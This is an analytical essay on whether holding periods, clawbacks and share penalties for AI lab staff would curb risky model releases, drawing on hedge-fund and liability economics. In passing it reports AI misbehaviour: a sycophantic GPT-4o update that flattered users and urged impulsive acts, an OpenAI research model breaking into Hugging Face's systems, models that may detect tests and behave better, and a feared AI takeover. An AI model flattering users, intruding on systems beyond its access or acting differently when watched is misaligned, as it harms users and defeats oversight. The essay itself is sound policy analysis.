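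Share prices also move a lot for reasons unrelated to model safety. Anthropic's shares fell 27% in four trading sessions, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $81.91 on 24 November. That is more than fifty times the effect of the $7 billion bill. During the slide, MarketWatch pointed to the number of shares that insiders would soon be free to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a similar fall at Cerebras, an AI chip maker, where staff who kept their shares saw the price drop sharply within six months of the listing. Such swings give employees good reason to sell early just to diversify, and each sale reduces how much they could lose from a later failure.

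Unsold shares can also give staff a reason to keep quiet. Before a release, an engineer who expects to hold her shares for years would want to find and fix a dangerous defect. After the release, she might prefer that nobody discover the defect until she has sold, so her next selling date would matter more to her than the date of any harm. This is one argument for paying cash, rather than shares, to the people who assess a model's risks.

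### How close this comes to an annual fee

Selling shares resembles a performance fee in its timing, because the employee keeps the money even if the apparent success later proves false. In one respect, a share sale pays out even earlier, because a fee comes from a gain the fund has already recorded, while the price of a lab's shares mostly reflects profits investors expect many years from now. According to Novaknown, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its previous year's sales on 24 November, and it had made an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter. An employee who sold shares that day was paid for profits that the company had not yet made and that a severe failure could prevent it from ever making.

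A share buyer can offer less if the company's releases look reckless, whereas an investor in a hedge fund owes a performance fee set by a formula, whatever the investor thinks of the manager's methods. An employee who expects to sell shares would then have a reason to care about caution. This incentive works only for dangers that buyers can see. Buyers who do not know of a latent defect will pay as if the model were sound.

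The similarity also depends on how much of their stock each person sells. It is close for employees who sell at every opportunity, and closer still for cash pay. It is weakest for founders, who have the most say over releases and have sold the smallest part of their holdings. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, which was only about 1.4% of the stake held by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Each founder kept about 237 million shares. Between the first trade and the close on 24 November, the value of each founder's remaining shares fell by roughly $7 billion to about $19 billion.

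A founder in that position has far more to lose from a ruinous release than any hedge-fund manager who withdraws his fees. But the stake may deter the founder less than its size suggests, because someone with $280 million in cash would still be extremely rich after losing the other $19 billion. An engineer with $1.6 million in the bank and $6.4 million in shares might feel the loss of those shares much more.

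## Whether a model release resembles a bet with a hidden rare loss

The argument's second premise is that some releases may turn out badly long after launch. Without that danger, the shares that lab staff keep could not make them careful. Oz's fund is the clearest example of a hidden rare loss, and a model release resembles it more closely in some respects than in others.

| Feature | Oz's fund | Release of an AI model |
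|---|---|---|
| Usual gain | Modest and steady | Often very large |
| Largest possible loss | What the investors put in | Possibly more than the developer is worth |
| Who bears the loss | Investors who chose the fund | Users, and people who never dealt with the developer |
| Odds of the loss | The option's price gives an estimate | Nobody has a reliable estimate |
| Ending the risk | Buy the options back | Switch off a hosted model; nobody can recall published weights |
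| Cause and decision-maker | One position, one manager | Many combined changes, a group decision |

### A larger gain and a larger loss

The gain from a successful model is often larger than the modest gain usual in a Taleb distribution. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that people inside OpenAI saw GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as a growth engine that helped ChatGPT make big jumps in daily users. A useful model also benefits its users, so stopping a release may mean giving up something valuable, whereas the world would have lost nothing if Oz had been stopped. A pay rule that makes developers more cautious can therefore do harm as well as good.

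A larger gain can justify a higher risk, but the developer still needs to know the risk. If success brings a gain of G and failure brings a loss of L, the bet breaks even when the chance of failure is G / (G + L). For example, a release that would bring the world either $10 billion in benefits or $1 trillion in damage breaks even at about a 1% chance of failure. At a 0.5% risk, the release gains about $5 billion on average, and at 2% it loses about $10 billion.

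The most extreme version of the argument puts no limit on L. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares releasing a powerful new model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The loss he considers is an AI taking control from humans and perhaps killing them all. Even a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying would mean 8,000 deaths on average.

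Häggström bases his case on his judgement that the present risk is in double-digit percentages, not on this figure. Decision theorists have long distrusted multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and he points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. He offers no calculation for his double-digit estimate and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower will find the comparison with the taxi much less convincing.

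Deferred pay can matter only for severe failures that leave the employer, the courts and the employee in place, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Human extinction is the wrong example because nobody would be left to return a bonus or collect it.

### People who never agreed to the bet

Oz's investors chose his fund and could leave every December. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in a law-review article on "algorithmic black swans" that the harm from AI will fall largely on people who had no such choice. A black swan, another of Taleb's terms, is an extreme event that is hard to foresee but easy to explain afterwards.

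Kolt gives the example of a tool that writes code. If the code has security holes, most of the harm falls on people who use the finished software and may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to recover their losses from the tool's maker, because the programmer who failed to check the code may share the blame and each victim may have lost too little to sue. The total damage may also be more than the company could pay. Kolt concludes that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm they may cause and will spend too little on preventing it.

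The lawsuits against OpenAI partly answer Kolt's argument, since they show that victims can sometimes trace harm to a developer and sue. But those cases involve people who used the product themselves. The victims Kolt describes are one or two steps removed from the product, which makes it harder for them to trace the harm and sue.

Häggström adds that developers have not asked for the public's permission. He accepts that individual consent cannot work, because giving everyone a veto would block any large project, and he calls for democratic consent instead. Investors can refuse a contract that lets the manager keep his fees after a crash, but the public has no part in writing an engineer's contract.

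### Odds that nobody can calculate

Oz could read the odds of a crash from the price of his options, but no comparable number exists for a model release. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of advanced AI lack more than data, because they cannot even list the events whose probabilities they would like to know. When a new drug might damage the liver, by contrast, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need to estimate only how often the drug will cause it.

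Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. One exercise describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner and wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, because an implausible story tends to look weaker once someone has to spell it out. The method would not give odds for dangers that nobody has thought of, and a latent failure may well be one of those.

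A natural objection is that developers have released many models and none has caused a society-wide disaster. Häggström grants this but attributes it mostly to the models' limited abilities so far. If each of 100 releases had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe would be less than 1 in 30,000, so the clean record is strong evidence against a risk that high. If each had carried a 2% risk, the chance would be 13%, so the record is much weaker evidence against a risk of that size. The record also covers only past models, while the worry is about more capable ones.

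The 2% figure comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2023 gave it as the highest risk of extinction he would accept for continuing AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, since the risks add up. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of survival falls below half after 35 releases. That calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the danger depends mainly on a single unknown, such as whether current training methods can keep very capable models under control, many releases would share the same risk and the total would grow more slowly.

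### Withdrawing a model

Oz could limit his loss by buying back his options, though the price would rise as a crash came closer. A developer that runs a model on computers it controls has a better option, because it can switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every customer. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

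However, if a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, mention companies that may run custom versions of open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek in private data centres. If a dangerous defect comes to light, the developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

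Even a hosted model can be awkward to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions when the company prepared to remove it again the following February. Outside developers kept access through OpenAI's programming interface. Withdrawal also cannot undo harm already done, such as data theft.

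Launching a hosted model is only the first of many decisions. A developer that keeps the model running after a warning is like a manager who leaves a dangerous position open, and may deserve more blame for that than for the launch. If the developer publishes the weights, nearly everything depends on the initial decision to release them.

### Many changes and a group decision

The causes of a model's failure may be much harder to separate than those of Structured Alpha's losses, which prosecutors could trace to Tournant and his cheaper options. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

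OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

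Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process didn't specifically test for it. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Its account names no individual. An employer that wanted to take back a bonus would have had to choose among whoever proposed the new training signal, whoever combined the changes, the testers who did not press their doubts and the managers who overrode them. Kolt expects responsibility for large disasters to be even harder to assign, because they arise from the interaction of technology, organisations and regulation. Finance has some of the same difficulty, since probably few people in AIG's London unit decided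 how much default risk to sell. But a fund usually has a named manager with authority over its positions and a fee that depends on them.

### How long a defect takes to surface

A fund's crash risk stays hidden until the crash, when the loss appears almost at once in the value of its positions. But a model can do harm for months before anyone recognises the cause. The discovery delay, the time between a model's release and the recognition of a defect, therefore includes both the wait until the defect does harm and the wait until somebody connects that harm to the model.

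| Problem | Release | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Rollback from 28 April 2025 |
| Weaker safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations | May 2024, for GPT-4o | Public acknowledgement on 26 August 2025 | Update to the default model by October 2025; GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT from February 2026 |
| Suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Shutdown on 12 June 2026; return on 1 July |

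The problem with the sycophantic update showed up quickly. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The defect was easy to spot because it affected many people's ordinary conversations.

The weakness in long conversations took far longer to become public. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The chatbot might direct a suicidal user to a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. A short test would not reveal this. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* that the post appeared soon after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Raine,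 who was 16, had died by suicide that April after extensive exchanges with ChatGPT. His death came about 11 months after GPT-4o's release, and OpenAI's acknowledgement came four months after his death.

OpenAI responded in stages. By late October 2025 it had updated ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that this reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. GPT-4o remained available to paying users until 13 February 2026, and to some business customers until April. OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder reports that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

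The 15 months between GPT-4o's release and the acknowledgement are only a rough measure of how long the weakness went undiscovered. OpenAI may have known of it before writing about it. OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by April 2025, so the weakness may have appeared or worsened after the original release.

Legal action came later still. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Those suits cover more than one model, and the courts have yet to rule on them. A two-year holding period that began with GPT-4o's release would have ended in May 2026, after OpenAI's acknowledgement but before any of the nine states sued. If the employer had waited for a court to establish what went wrong, the period would have run out first.

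None of these cases was a catastrophe, although some of the alleged harm to individuals was extremely serious. The third was a disputed flaw with no known victims. We therefore don't know how long a catastrophic failure would take to discover. It might be discovered quickly, because a disaster that harms thousands of people at once is harder to miss than a series of private tragedies. It might also take much longer than 15 months. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so no version has been out long enough for a defect that takes five years to surface to have appeared. Häggström notes that people have kept finding new abilities in advanced models for many months after release, and some of those abilities may be dangerous.

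A model can also cause severe harm before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If pay were held back for a period starting at launch, that period would never have started for the research model.

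### Three kinds of developer

When a serious defect surfaces two years after a release, the developer may have known about it and hidden it, may never have looked for it, or may have looked carefully and found nothing. The harm can be the same in all three cases, but pay affects each case differently.

Pay has the most influence over a developer who knows of the danger and hides it. Such a person is in Tournant's position, and would have less reason to hide the danger if their pay were still at risk in two or three years. The eight states that sued in October describe OpenAI in roughly these terms. They allege, but have not proved, that it advertised its products as safe although whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had given it reason to know of the dangers.

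A developer who does not look for hidden risks is a harder case, and possibly a more common one. Strauss and colleagues examined generative-AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that only 4% of those from five large AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. They argue that companies have financial reasons not to seek or publicise findings that might hurt their products. The evidence for deliberate neglect is thin, however, because the share at six leading universities, which do not sell chatbots, was only 6%, and companies do not publish all their research.

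Whether pay would lead this developer to look for dangers depends on what triggers the penalty. If employees lose money only over dangers they knew about, they have a reason not to test. If they lose it whenever a severe defect comes to light, they have a reason to search, at least where a search could find something. For example, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before April 2025, and it added such tests afterwards.

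If no available test would reveal a flaw, a developer that looked for it and was unlucky could not have found it by looking harder. Häggström argues that this will often happen. No finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, and a sufficiently capable model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Fable 5 may be an example. Anthropic reports that its own teams, the US and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch, and found no method that worked broadly. The company understood that the government had since learned of a way past them. It maintains that the technique, as demonstrated to it, exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities.

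Pay could affect even a careful developer's decisions, though. Anthropic suspected that no model could resist every such attempt, so it had to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, when it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Staff with deferred pay at stake might favour such pauses more often. That would be an improvement if labs now release too readily, but it would delay work needlessly if they are already cautious enough.

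The boundaries between the three are not sharp in practice. Before releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI's staff had run many tests but none for sycophancy, and colleagues had warned them. Someone deciding whether to cancel their bonuses could have argued for either negligence or bad luck.

### Motives other than money

Leaders of AI companies have spoken openly about the general danger. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. But whether a particular model carries that danger remains hidden. Since these leaders know of the risk, Häggström suggests four reasons they might continue despite it: they think somebody else will build the technology anyway, they believe humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first, they are confident they can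 handle the danger, and they have ordinary commercial incentives. The reasons Kolt lists for the companies are economic, scientific and prestige-related.

The threat of losing pay would affect people with these motives differently. It should have the most effect on someone who is in the business for the money, and almost none on someone who believes that a release will protect humanity from a less careful rival, because losing even a very large bonus is trivial by comparison. A confident developer, like Cassano at AIG, will assume that the penalty will never apply. The effect is less obvious for someone who thinks that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Holding back may seem to do the world no good, but if only staff at the lab responsible for the harm would lose their pay, that person has a private reason to let another lab go first.

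Prestige and scientific credit come early, as Oz's fees do. Colleagues and newspapers celebrate a new model at launch, and an employer cannot take back fame or the satisfaction of having made a discovery. A later disaster could impose some penalty by ruining a reputation, but only if the public knows who was responsible, which it may not after a group decision.

Häggström calls speculation about other people's psychology "fraught", and his evidence is mainly public statements by a few company leaders, which reveal little about the engineers and testers who work under them. The bonuses OpenAI paid to keep its staff suggest that money affects where these people work. It may not affect how they judge a model's safety, since an engineer might accept the highest offer and still report every defect.

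Some employees also have non-financial reasons for caution. A tester who already wants to delay a launch does not need the threat of a clawback. Protecting that tester's bonus if they speak up may matter more.

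## How much a holding period or clawback changes the decision to release

If an employer can cancel a bonus after a failure, a risky release becomes less rewarding, but only in proportion to the chance that the employer will cancel it. When severe failures are rare, that chance is small, and the developer can expect to earn almost as much as if the bonus could not be cancelled. A simple model shows how small the change is and what would make it larger.

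### An illustrative model of one release

Suppose a developer earns a bonus B if the company releases a model and nothing if it doesn't. The model has probability q of containing a latent severe failure. If the failure surfaces within the holding period and someone traces it to the release, the employer cancels or takes back the whole bonus. For a model that has such a failure, call the chance of this f. The developer's expected pay from the release is then

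B × (1 − qf)

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real lab. Suppose B is $1 million, q is 2%, and hidden failures take five years on average to surface. If a failure that is still hidden has about an 18% chance of surfacing each year, a holding period of T years catches a fraction f = 1 − exp(−T/5) of all failures.

| Holding period | Failures caught (f) | Expected pay |
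|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1,000,000 |
| 2 years | 33% | $993,000 |
| 4 years | 55% | $989,000 |
| 10 years | 86% | $983,000 |
| Every failure caught | 100% | $980,000 |

Even a perfect clawback reduces the developer's expected pay by only 2% for a release with a 2% chance of disaster. The five-year average for failures to surface is a guess, but a better estimate would hardly change this result. If failures took only 15 months on average, 96% would surface within a four-year holding period, and expected pay would still be about $981,000.

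The same rule would hurt Oz more, because his fund had a 41% chance of crashing within five years. If he had to return all his performance and management fees after a crash, his expected fees from good years would fall from about $19 million to about $16 million.

Waiting for the bonus costs the developer far more than the risk of losing it. A four-year wait reduces the bonus's value by about $177,000 for someone who discounts future money at 5% a year, while the risk of cancellation reduces it by $11,000. Staff might therefore object strongly to a holding period that barely affects their incentives. Careful and careless developers lose the same amount by waiting, so the wait gives neither a reason to be careful. The employer could remove this cost by paying interest.

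### What safety testing is worth to the developer

A holding period might still persuade a developer to test a model more thoroughly before release. Suppose extra testing would cut the risk of a severe failure from 2% to 0.5%, and such a failure would do $10 billion of harm. The testing would then prevent $150 million of expected harm. It would be worth nothing to a developer who receives the bonus immediately, about $8,300 to one with a four-year holding period, and $15,000 to one who faces a perfect clawback, which is still only $1 for every $10,000 of expected harm prevented.

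Testing also takes up the developer's time, and it may turn up a problem that leads the company to abandon the release. If the chance of losing the bonus that way were above 1.5%, a developer who cared only about pay would skip the testing, even under a perfect clawback.

A thousand employees with the same bonus would together gain $15 million from the testing, which could pay for a lot of it. But an engineer who gives up her weekends to run the tests makes the whole sacrifice herself and gets only a thousandth of the gain. The employer can solve this by hiring testers, but then it is no longer relying on the clawback.

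Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, explain why bonuses are an expensive way to buy this kind of diligence. They compare two employees who can each make an unobservable effort that costs them the equivalent of £10,000. A scientist's effort creates a 1% chance of an invention worth £1 billion. A risk manager's effort removes a 1% chance that a £1 billion bank will collapse. To get the effort, the employer must promise each of them £1 million for a good outcome. The scientist collects only one time in a hundred, so the promise costs £10,000 on average. A risk manager would collect 99 times in a hundred without making the effort and collects every time after making it, so the bank pays £1 million for £10,000 worth of effort.

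The necessary reward is the personal cost of the effort divided by the reduction in risk. People who dislike risk need a smaller reward, because they will work to avoid a large loss even if it is unlikely. Using a typical estimate of risk aversion, Noe and Young reduce the £1 million to about £330,000, which is still 33 times the cost of the effort. They doubt that a bank could save money by hiring only very cautious people, since applicants who don't mind risk would have good reason to hide that.

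### A penalty large enough to stop the release

A developer who loses only the bonus after a failure still does better on average by releasing the model than by holding it back. For pay alone to make the release unattractive, a failure must also cost the developer some of their other money. With a further penalty of P and every failure caught, the release is worth B(1 − q) − qP to the developer. This falls to zero when

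P = B(1 − q) / q

In the example, the necessary penalty is $49 million. A four-year holding period, which misses almost half the failures, would raise it to about $90 million. If the release had a 0.5% risk and every failure were caught, the penalty would have to be $199 million.

Most releases, however, are presumably worth making. A $49 million penalty would lead a purely self-interested developer to release models with less than a 2% risk of failure and hold back the rest. If a release would bring the world $100 million in benefits and a failure would do $10 billion of harm, the break-even risk is about 1%, so the penalty should be $99 million. Nobody can set the penalty accurately without knowing both the benefits and the harm.

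An employer that cannot impose such penalties could instead pay staff so well for ordinary results that they would not risk losing the money. In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi calculate how much this would take. In their model, a manager can secretly gamble, which raises the chance of success by ρ but adds a chance δ of disaster. To give the manager a reason to work for success, it must pay λ more than an ordinary result. To deter gambling, an ordinary result must then pay at least ρλ/δ. If success pays an extra $1 million and gambling makes it 10 percentage points more likely, the manager must receive $5 million for an ordinary result when the chance of disaster is 2%, and $20 million when it is 0.5%. When disasters are rare enough, investors do better to tolerate the gambling or abandon the project.

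DeMarzo and colleagues also find a much cheaper solution for cases where a disaster reveals who was careful. A building that survives an earthquake is good evidence that the builder did not cut corners, whereas a year without an oil spill might be luck. Investors can therefore promise the manager a bonus that they pay only if a disaster strikes and the firm survives it. In the example with a 2% chance of disaster, this bonus would still have to be $5 million, but investors would rarely have to pay it, so its expected cost would be only $100,000.

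The closest equivalent for AI might be a new attack that hackers try on many companies' models at once. A lab could promise its safety staff a large bonus if its model withstood the attack. This extends the finance argument, and the bonus would not help with a defect found in only one company's model. DeMarzo and colleagues suggest that investors could fund such a bonus with options that pay when rival firms collapse, but warn that this would give managers a reason to bring rivals down.

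*Risking Other People's Money* also finds that managers who have performed badly may gamble even under the best possible contract, because they have little pay left to lose. The same might be true at a lab whose shares have already lost most of their value.

### Adding $20 million of shares

Many lab employees have much more than a bonus to lose. If the developer in the model also held $20 million of shares that the employer could cancel after a severe failure, such a failure would cost the developer $21 million, including the bonus.

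| | Only the bonus at risk | Bonus and $20 million of shares at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from release, 4-year holding period | $989,000 | $769,000 |
| Expected gain from release, 10-year holding period | $983,000 | $637,000 |
| Expected gain from release, every failure caught | $980,000 | $580,000 |
| Value of testing, 4-year holding period | $8,300 | $173,000 |
| Value of testing, 10-year holding period | $13,000 | $272,000 |
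| Value of testing, every failure caught | $15,000 | $315,000 |

The developer still gains from the release, and would at any risk of failure below about 4.8%. The shares have a much larger effect on testing, which is now worth 21 times as much to the developer. If the tests caught every failure, the developer would run them even if they had a one-in-three chance of ending the release. The developer's $315,000 gain from testing is only about 0.2% of the harm prevented, but it may be enough, because it only has to outweigh the trouble and delay that testing causes the developer.

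Most people would fear losing $20 million more than these averages suggest. If the developer had another $4 million in savings and the degree of risk aversion that Noe and Young use, the highest risk they would accept would fall from 4.8% to about 3%. They would still go ahead with the release that has a 2% risk.

A lab can create this incentive more cheaply than Noe and Young's bank can. The bank has to find £1 million of new money for its risk manager, while the lab only has to attach a condition to shares it has already promised to recruit and keep staff. Staff would want something in return, since the condition costs a developer up to $400,000 on average for each release with a 2% risk, and more if the developer dislikes risk.

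The lab should not, however, offer more compensation for riskier releases. Noe and Young describe a similar mistake in a proposal to pay bankers' bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. Investors demand higher interest on such bonds when the bank is riskier, which makes up for the greater chance of loss. The bankers would therefore lose nothing on average by taking more risk, and they would gain if their bonuses rose with the bank's returns. A developer who received an extra $400,000 for every release with a 2% risk would be in the same position.

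### Penalties that nobody can collect

Even $21 million is tiny next to $10 billion of harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies "judgment-proof" people, who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Such people take part in dangerous activities too often, and take too little care when they do. The developer in the model has the same reason to prevent $10 billion of harm as to prevent $100 billion.

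Shavell (2005) discusses a minimum asset requirement, which would bar people from a dangerous activity unless they could pay for the harm they might cause. That may be reasonable for a trucking firm, but a $10 billion requirement would exclude practically every engineer.

A company can pay far more than its staff can. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout concludes that a bill that size could have bankrupted many AI start-ups in mid-2025, but not Alphabet or Microsoft. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was an uncertain case, but by late November 2026 the same bill would have been little more than 1% of its value.

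Trout also doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason AI companies take too little care. Trout suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Shavell's model leaves out future profits and motives other than money, which may matter more. If Trout is right about the people who run the companies, putting their personal shares at risk might not change their decisions much either.

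A large enough catastrophe may also leave nobody to impose the penalty. If it bankrupts the employer, the developer's unpaid bonus and shares become nearly worthless with or without a clawback clause. The developer keeps any money already received unless someone acting for the bankrupt company sues for it. Nobody can collect if the courts or the developer do not survive.

If half of the 2% risk in the model came from catastrophes like these, a perfect clawback would reduce the bonus's expected value by $10,000 instead of $20,000. The clawback might also draw attention away from the worst dangers. A developer with limited time would gain from testing for failures that could trigger it, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, but not from testing for those that would destroy the company.

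Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was higher. Weil proposes extra damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that a company can still pay for but that could have been much worse.

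An employer could apply the same idea to pay by cancelling bonuses after near misses. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a near miss, ten times its chance of a severe failure, and testing would cut the chance of a near miss to 5%. If every near miss cancelled the $1 million bonus, the testing would be worth $150,000 to the developer, compared with $15,000 if only severe failures did. A much smaller bonus could then give the same incentive to test, and the employer could cancel it without waiting for a disaster. But some dangers may give no warning, as a blog post on the website of LawAI, a legal research group, acknowledges about the proposal for damages. Staff would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which are easier to hide than disasters.

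After an ordinary failure, malus is easier to apply than clawback. Sources told The Hedge Fund Law Report that when hedge-fund managers speak of a clawback, they usually mean withholding a bonus they have not yet paid. In the model, an employer that had already handed over the $20 million of shares might recover only part of their value, and the testing would then be worth correspondingly less.

Limited assets matter less when people who took proper care owe nothing. Shavell compares strict liability, where people pay whenever they cause harm, with a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because care removes the liability entirely instead of making it less likely. If developers who had done the extra testing could keep their pay after a failure, the testing would be worth $20,000 to them with only the bonus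 at risk and $420,000 with the shares as well, a third more than under strict liability.

A negligence rule requires someone to decide how much testing is enough and check that it was done. Noe and Young point out that armies can punish sentries severely for sleeping on duty because it is easy to see whether a sentry is asleep. It would be much harder for an outsider to tell whether a risk manager was really looking for threats. Safety testing is probably somewhere in between, because test records exist, but even a long list of completed tests may not include the one that would have revealed the problem.

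### Why deferred fees still reward managers without skill

Another objection from finance is that deferred pay does not keep unskilled people out. Foster and Young distinguish between alignment, which means giving whoever has the job a reason to act in the investors' interests, and separation, which means attracting skilled managers while keeping out those who only imitate them. They think deferred pay, equity stakes and penalties can partly achieve alignment, but they find that none achieves separation.

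*Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* (Young, 2008) is a letter replying to the economist Raghuram Rajan, who had proposed deferring bonuses until investors could be reasonably sure that the profits were real. It describes a manager who uses options to beat the US stock market by 5% a year, with a 5% chance each year of losing everything. The manager gets no bonus for ten years, then receives 20% of the total excess return if the fund has survived. The fund has about a 60% chance of surviving. If it starts with $100 million and the market ends the decade where it began, the bonus would be about $12.6 million. The manager's expected bonus is therefore about $7.5 million, even without any skill.

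Shorter deferrals have even less effect. Noe and Young describe a trader with $500 million who takes the same 5% risk of a crash each year. Annual bonuses would pay him $5 million for every year without a crash, or $25 million over five good years. If the bank instead waits five years and then pays him 20% of the total excess return, he receives about $28 million if there is no crash, because the gains have compounded. He has a 77% chance of receiving that, and his expected pay is about $21.5 million under either scheme. The comparison slightly understates the effect of deferral because it calculates the annual bonuses on a fund that never grows. If the bonuses grew with the fund, deferral would cut his expected pay by about a tenth.

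Foster and Young reach a similar result for pay that depends only on a fund's final value. In their example, a manager starts with $100 million and fakes an extra 3% a year for ten years while the benchmark doubles. If the fee is 20% of the final excess return, the manager has a 74% chance of receiving $13.8 million and a 26% chance of receiving nothing.

An equity stake does not change how much an imitator can expect to earn relative to a skilled manager. After the ten years, the expected value of the imitator's stake is 74% of the skilled manager's, the same ratio as for their expected fees. Requiring a larger stake increases what both have invested but does not change that ratio.

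Penalties take money from managers whose funds crash, but in this example they deter the skilled manager as much as the imitator. To guarantee payment, the manager must put the money in escrow, an account that neither side can touch until the contract ends. If the escrow is $10 million, the skilled manager gives up the chance to invest it herself and turn it into $13.4 million, measured against the benchmark. She will accept the contract only if her fees are at least $3.4 million. At that fee, the imitator has a 74% chance of earning $3.4 million and a 26% chance of losing the $10 million. His expected gain and expected loss are both about $2.6 million, so he breaks even at the same fee as she does.

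This is true for any escrow and any level of skill. If the escrow is δ and the skilled manager multiplies money by X relative to the benchmark, she needs fees of at least δ(X − 1). The imitator succeeds with probability 1/X, so he needs fees/X to exceed δ(1 − 1/X), which gives the same minimum. A penalty that keeps out imitators who don't mind risk therefore keeps out skilled managers too. In the published version of their work, Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from imitators using only a fund's returns.

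### Whether the penalty result applies to AI labs

The escrow result depends on the assumption that a skilled manager could have made unusually high returns on the escrowed money. An engineer who is good at making models safe usually couldn't, because her skill is useful at a lab with expensive computers and hundreds of colleagues but doesn't help her choose investments. If the escrow held an index fund and she received the gains at the end, she would lose little by leaving her savings there.

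A penalty might therefore separate careful developers from careless ones at a lab. Suppose both must put $10 million of shares in escrow and lose them after a severe failure. A careful developer with a 0.5% risk of failure expects to lose $50,000, and a careless one with a 2% risk expects to lose $200,000. If the lab offers $100,000 in extra pay for accepting the condition, the careful developer gains $50,000 on average and the careless one loses $100,000. Foster and Young's theorem rules out such an offer for hedge funds, but not for labs.

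The theorem comes closer to applying to a star researcher who could use the money to start a rival company. For that person, leaving $10 million in escrow might mean giving up a much larger return, and the lab would have to raise their pay to make up for it.

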